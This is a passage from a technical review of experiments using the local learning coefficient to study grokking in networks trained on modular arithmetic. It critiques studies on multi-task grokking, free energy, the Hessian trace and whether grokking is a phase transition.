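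The training set always had 16,900 examples, and the share of addition problems varied from 30% to 70%. If no example was repeated, an even mix covered about 66% of each operation's table, while a mix with 70% addition covered about 93% of the addition table and 40% of the multiplication table. Grokking is very sensitive to the amount of data, so the network should generalise first on the more common operation, and the separate test losses showed that it did.

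The LLC rose quickly while the network memorised, then fell as it generalised, as the simple account of grokking predicts. The decline began earlier when the mix was more uneven, which fits the faster grokking of the dominant operation. These results are better evidence than the hackathon's curve, because a falling training loss can make the LLC rise but cannot make it fall.

The participant had predicted distinct stages for addition and multiplication. But every mix had only one decline, and the participant concluded that the data did not show these stages.

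Noise is part of the reason. Training on both operations produced sudden spikes in the loss, which training on addition alone had not. The participant tried different optimisers, learning-rate schedules, layer normalisation and many other settings, but none removed the spikes. They may come from the "slingshot mechanism", an instability that some researchers consider integral to grokking. The participant suspected that the spikes, and perhaps the sampler's settings, had made the LLC curves rougher. The participant also smoothed the graphs with a rolling average, which can merge two nearby drops into one.

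Another possibility is that there was only one transition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* reports that some mixtures of modular tasks "co-grok", meaning the network generalises on all of them at once. That might apply to the most even mixes here, but it cannot explain the uneven ones, where the test losses separated. Staggered generalisation is also well documented in similar networks. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained transformers on several modular operations together and found that multiplication generalised before addition, with consistent delays across random seeds.

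It is also not obvious that addition and multiplication share a circuit. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. In *The Discrete Log Clock*, Nguyen analysed a transformer that had grokked multiplication modulo 113. Nguyen found that its embedding uses only a few frequencies, as in addition, under the Fourier transform suited to multiplication, but many frequencies under the ordinary transform. A network that does both operations may therefore need two different circular arrangements of the same numbers.

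The most likely explanation is that the LLC is a single number for the whole network. Suppose that learning addition lowers it by 60 between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and learning multiplication lowers it by another 60 between steps 3,000 and 7,000. The LLC would then fall continuously from step 1,000 to step 7,000. It would fall faster between steps 3,000 and 5,000, but a rough, smoothed curve would easily hide that change in slope. Circuits form slowly enough for such overlaps to be common. In Nanda and colleagues' run, circuit formation and cleanup together took more than 12,000 epochs.

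The LLC can therefore show that a network is becoming simpler without showing which abilities it is acquiring or how many. Restricted loss avoids this problem because a researcher can calculate it separately for each circuit's frequencies. The closest equivalent for the LLC would be to run the sampler twice at each checkpoint, once on the addition examples and once on the multiplication examples, and see whether the two curves fall at different times.

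## Larger tests and exact formulas, 2025 and 2026

Free energy ranks the memorising and generalising solutions, but the theory does not predict when training will move from one to the other. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the hypothesis that the number of steps between memorising and grokking grows exponentially with the drop in free energy. The hypothesis is based on the Arrhenius equation in chemistry, in which the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy.

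### Free energy and the time to grok

Lakkapragada trained 500 networks of Panickssery and Vaintrob's design at p = 53, using 40% of the table as training data. The training took more than seven days of continuous computing, and only 168 of the networks grokked. For each of these, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after grokking, calculated the change in free energy, and plotted it against the logarithm of the time to grok. The fitted line sloped downwards, but its R² (the share of the variation the line explains) was low.

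Lakkapragada counts the downward slope as support for the hypothesis, but the sign of the plotted change in free energy is unclear. Lakkapragada defines the change as the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after it. This difference is positive when grokking lowers the free energy, but Lakkapragada also describes the change as negative. If the plot uses the stated definition, larger drops in free energy went with faster grokking, which contradicts the hypothesis. The slope supports the hypothesis only if the plot uses the opposite sign.

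The design has two other weaknesses. In chemistry, the energy in the equation is the height of the barrier that a reaction must cross, which can be high even when the start and end states differ little. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers to future work. The analysis also omits the 332 networks that did not grok. Some of them may have been slow, in which case the longest waits are missing from the data.

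A second test used 60 toy models of superposition, the kind of network in which Chen and colleagues studied transitions between polygons. This time the line sloped upwards, but a cruder method of detecting the transitions made it slope downwards. Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. So far there is little evidence that the size of the drop in free energy predicts when a network will grok.

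### A feature count beside the LLC

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compared the LLC with another general measure of complexity, an effective count of the network's features. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. The count is the exponential of the entropy of the features' shares of the total activity. Ten equally active features give a count of 10, and the count falls towards 1 if one of them dominates.

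In a small network that grokked addition modulo 53, the LLC rose early in training and then fell smoothly. The feature count dropped sharply at epoch 60, just as the network generalised. The correlation between the two was 0.908, but any two quantities that fall during training will correlate strongly. The difference in shape is more informative, because only the feature count marked the moment of generalisation in this run.

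One would also expect a smooth decline if the LLC were tracking a circuit as it slowly formed. Checking this would require knowing how much of the circuit was present at each epoch. Bereska and colleagues describe their applications of the feature count, including this one, as preliminary and exploratory.

### One hundred runs at p = 53

Cullen and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments on the LLC in modular addition. Their network has one hidden layer of K neurons. Each neuron adds a weight for input a to a weight for input b, squares the sum, and passes the result to the p outputs through p more weights. Training minimises the squared error of the outputs.

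The main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024, with a very weak weight decay of 0.00001. The standard setup uses 40% of the table, or about 1,124 pairs, and runs for 100,000 epochs with a checkpoint every 100. The curves are averages over 100 random seeds.

Training accuracy levelled off almost immediately, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low for a long time. The LLC rose to a peak and then fell as held-out accuracy climbed. Cullen and colleagues found similar curves when they changed the modulus p, the width, the learning rate and the weight decay. This is good evidence that the LLC changes during grokking, since a falling training loss cannot explain the LLC's decrease.

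The timing is harder to judge. The LLC peaked before held-out accuracy jumped, so it could be an early signal. But its curve also closely mirrored the held-out loss, so it may give no earlier warning than that loss does. The curves are also averages over seeds. If some seeds grok earlier than others, averaging spreads each transition over a longer period and hides which quantity moved first in any one run.

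### What the LLC adds to the Hessian trace

Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. They estimated it by averaging the curvature along 100 random vectors. This method requires no sampler, so it has no step size or restoring force to tune.

The trace and the LLC stayed closely aligned until the end of grokking, peaking before the network generalised and then falling. After training and held-out accuracy levelled off, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network at this stage while making the loss steeper in the directions that remained important.

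During the transition itself, then, the LLC showed nothing that the trace did not. Its advantage came afterwards, when the network had already generalised.

The sampler's settings may explain both the match and the later divergence. Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 5, but Lau and colleagues' rule would give nβ ≈ 160 for this training set. If the loss around a checkpoint is quadratic with curvature h in some direction, that direction contributes ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ) to the estimated LLC once the sampler has settled.

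With these settings, doubling h from 0.01 to 0.02 nearly doubles the contribution, from 0.028 to 0.054, but doubling h from 10 to 20 raises it only from 0.492 to 0.496. The estimated LLC is therefore close to a rescaled Hessian trace when most directions are nearly flat. If a few directions later become much steeper, the trace rises but the estimate hardly changes. Repeating the runs with a higher nβ would show whether the two measures still agree.

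When Cullen and colleagues varied only the step size and γ for one trained network, the estimated LLC changed by orders of magnitude. They therefore kept the settings fixed in all their experiments and relied only on comparisons between estimates.

### Learning rate and the severity of grokking

Cullen and colleagues also asked whether the LLC could explain why some settings produce longer delays. They measured severity as the gap between training and held-out accuracy, averaged over the whole run. Runs that never reach 95% held-out accuracy score zero.

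Severity fell markedly as the learning rate rose, and so did the peak LLC. Cullen and colleagues suggest that large learning rates steer training away from the most complex memorising solutions, so the network spends less time memorising. They stress that this is an interpretation they have not derived from SLT.

A simpler possibility is that a higher learning rate lowers the severity score just by speeding up training. Suppose a network memorises at epoch 1,000 and generalises at epoch 50,000 of a 100,000-epoch run. If a higher learning rate makes both happen ten times faster, they occur at epochs 100 and 5,000. The severity score falls by a factor of ten, although generalisation still takes 50 times as long as memorisation. A score based on that ratio would distinguish a real reduction in grokking from faster training.

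### Two formulas in an unexpected order

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ in their type of network, to work out from theory which solution is simpler. In the generalising solution, each neuron has 3p weights, 2p incoming and p outgoing. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged, so one direction in the space of these weights has no effect. The other 3p − 1 directions per neuron do affect the output, which gives λ = ½K(3p − 1).

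For the memorising solution, they assume that the hidden neurons keep their random starting weights and only the output weights learn. Each output is then a weighted sum of K fixed features, and λ is half of p times the number of independent features, which puts it between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK.

Cullen and colleagues do not work out these values for their main network, but the substitution is simple.

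| Quantity at p = 53 and K = 1,024 | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λ of the generalising solution | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |
| λ of the memorising solution, hidden weights frozen | ½p(2p − 1) to ½pK | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Half the number of weights | 3pK/2 | 81,408 |
| Half the number of output values in the full table | p³/2 | 74,439 |

Cullen and colleagues present grokking as a move from a solution with a higher LLC to one with a lower LLC, but the formulas give the generalising solution the higher LLC, by a factor of about 3 to 29.

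The memorising formula holds the hidden weights fixed, while in the generalising formula every weight varies, so comparing the two does not show that the memorising solution is simpler. The sampler also varies every weight, so its estimate for a memorising network may be far from 27,136.

Whether or not the network has generalised, the generalising formula requires only that the solution is generic, meaning that there are no special relationships between its neurons. A generic memorising solution with all its weights free would get the same value of 80,896, so the formulas cannot establish which solution has the lower λ.

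The other two rows of the table suggest that 80,896 is too high. It is only 0.6% below half the number of weights, which would mean the network has almost no degeneracy. It also exceeds a limit set by the task. In this method, λ is half the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can alter the outputs, so it cannot exceed half the number of output values. The full addition table has 53 outputs for each of 2,809 pairs, which limits λ to 74,439. On the training pairs alone, the limit is about 29,800.

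The formula exceeds the limit because it assumes that the inputs can reveal any change in the function the network computes. In modular addition, every input consists of exactly one a and one b, so some changes never affect an output.

Cullen and colleagues partly address the problem in the revised version of the paper, where they call ½K(3p − 1) a "generic reference value" and say that trained networks may have a lower LLC. If a solution effectively uses fewer than K distinct neurons, that smaller number replaces K. The generalising solution's λ would fall below 27,136 with 343 effective neurons or fewer, about a third of the total, and below 2,783 with 35 or fewer. Cullen and colleagues do not report how many effective neurons their trained networks have or discuss the order of the two results.

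Their measurements cannot settle the matter either. With nβ = 30, a λ of 80,896 would put the average sampled loss about 2,700 above the checkpoint's, while a network that outputs zero for every input has a loss of only about 0.5 per example. The sampler would have to travel far outside the low-loss region it is supposed to measure. The experiments can, however, test how the estimate grows with p and K.

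### The conflict over width

In those tests, the final LLC grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts. The growth with p agrees with the hackathon result, but the growth with K does not, since Panickssery and Vaintrob found that larger networks and extra circuits hardly changed the estimate.

Cullen and colleagues take the LLC's growth with width as evidence that a wide network is more than a small one with spare neurons. Networks of every width they tested generalised, and spare neurons should leave the LLC unchanged. This would also rule out a single simple solution that networks of every size reach.

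Panickssery and Vaintrob had expected each extra circuit to raise the LLC when regularisation was very strong, but Cullen and colleagues used very weak weight decay. Their K = 1,024 network was also larger, with 162,816 weights, about 20 times as many as the largest network in the hackathon.

Some of the linear growth could also come from the sampler settings rather than the solution. Widening a network adds many directions in which the loss is only slightly curved, and at a low nβ each of them adds a little to the estimate. This would not fully remove the conflict, but it makes the growth weaker support for the formula than it first appears.

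### A collapse built into the model

In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) also use SLT to argue that grokking is a form of simplification. They trained 48-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and found several signs of simplification, including weights that became easier to compress and middle layers that the network could skip with almost no loss of accuracy.

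Zhang and colleagues' evidence about λ comes from a different, much simpler model, which they call the Singular Feature Machine. It has a p × p grid of weights, one for every pairing of a frequency of a with a frequency of b. After each update, the model deletes every weight below a threshold. They use half the number of remaining weights as a stand-in for λ. When the model memorises, the whole grid is active and the stand-in is p²/2, or about 4,705 at p = 97. When it generalises, only the diagonal remains and the stand-in is p/2, or about 49.

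These growth rates resemble the hackathon's, but they are not independent support. The model's training objective penalizes the number of active weights, so it is designed to collapse to a sparse solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the model as a source of hypotheses about transformers. They also note that the true λ can be much lower than their stand-in. They do not estimate the transformers' LLC.

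### Is grokking a true phase transition?

Much of this work describes grokking as a phase transition. In physics, the change at a phase transition becomes sharper without limit as the system grows, whereas a smooth crossover stays rounded at every size. A steep accuracy curve alone is therefore not enough to show that grokking is a phase transition in this sense.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether grokking is a true transition or a smooth crossover by treating the modulus p as the size of the system. They trained transformers on different shares of the addition table, then measured how concentrated each trained network's internal activity was in its five strongest directions and how much this varied across 50 random seeds. The peak in this variation should keep growing with p if the transition is real and level off if it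 is a smooth crossover.

The growing curve fitted better, by 11.4 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, in a first sweep and by 16.8 in a closer sweep with primes up to 397. Differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence. Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the change is continuous or a sudden jump between two states.

The transition Bi and colleagues found happens as the amount of training data changes, so it is closer to a Bayesian transition than to the switch within a single run. They did not use the LLC, but their result can be compared with the hackathon's fits. Those fits imply that the circuit becomes simpler than the lookup table at 8p pairs, which is 15% of the table at p = 53 and only 2% at p = 397. Bi and colleagues found a boundary near 40% at every size. The two results need not conflict, because the networks had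 only 40,000 steps to generalise. The boundary may reflect how much data they need to generalise in that time, and the circuit could be the simpler solution with much less data.

### The missing comparison

No study appears to plot the LLC against restricted or excluded loss from the same run. *Developmental Stages in Multi-Problem Grokking* used a setup close to Nanda and colleagues', but it compared the LLC only with ordinary test losses. The other experiments compared the LLC with test performance, the weight norm, the Hessian trace or a feature count. None of these quantities measures how much of the circuit has formed.

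Restricted loss may also give little warning on some tasks. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted it to a network trained to determine whether two numbers have the same parity. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. In their example run, the network had fitted its training data by epoch 375 but did not reach 95% test accuracy until around epoch 9,600.

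Lin and Wang found an earlier sign of change by briefly raising or lowering weight decay at different points in training. Early in the delay before generalisation, these changes had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. From about epoch 5,000, while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger weight decay reliably made the network generalise sooner and weaker weight decay made it generalise later. The same pattern appeared in modular addition.

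This method requires no knowledge of the circuit, but it takes a lot of compute and works only in hindsight. The example run needed 3,310 extra training runs, each continued until the network generalised or reached a time limit. The parity runs would still be a useful test for the LLC. In Timaeus's example notebook, the LLC and the weight norm followed almost the same curve. In the parity runs, the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the wait, so a clear change in the LLC during that time could not simply reflect the size of the weights.
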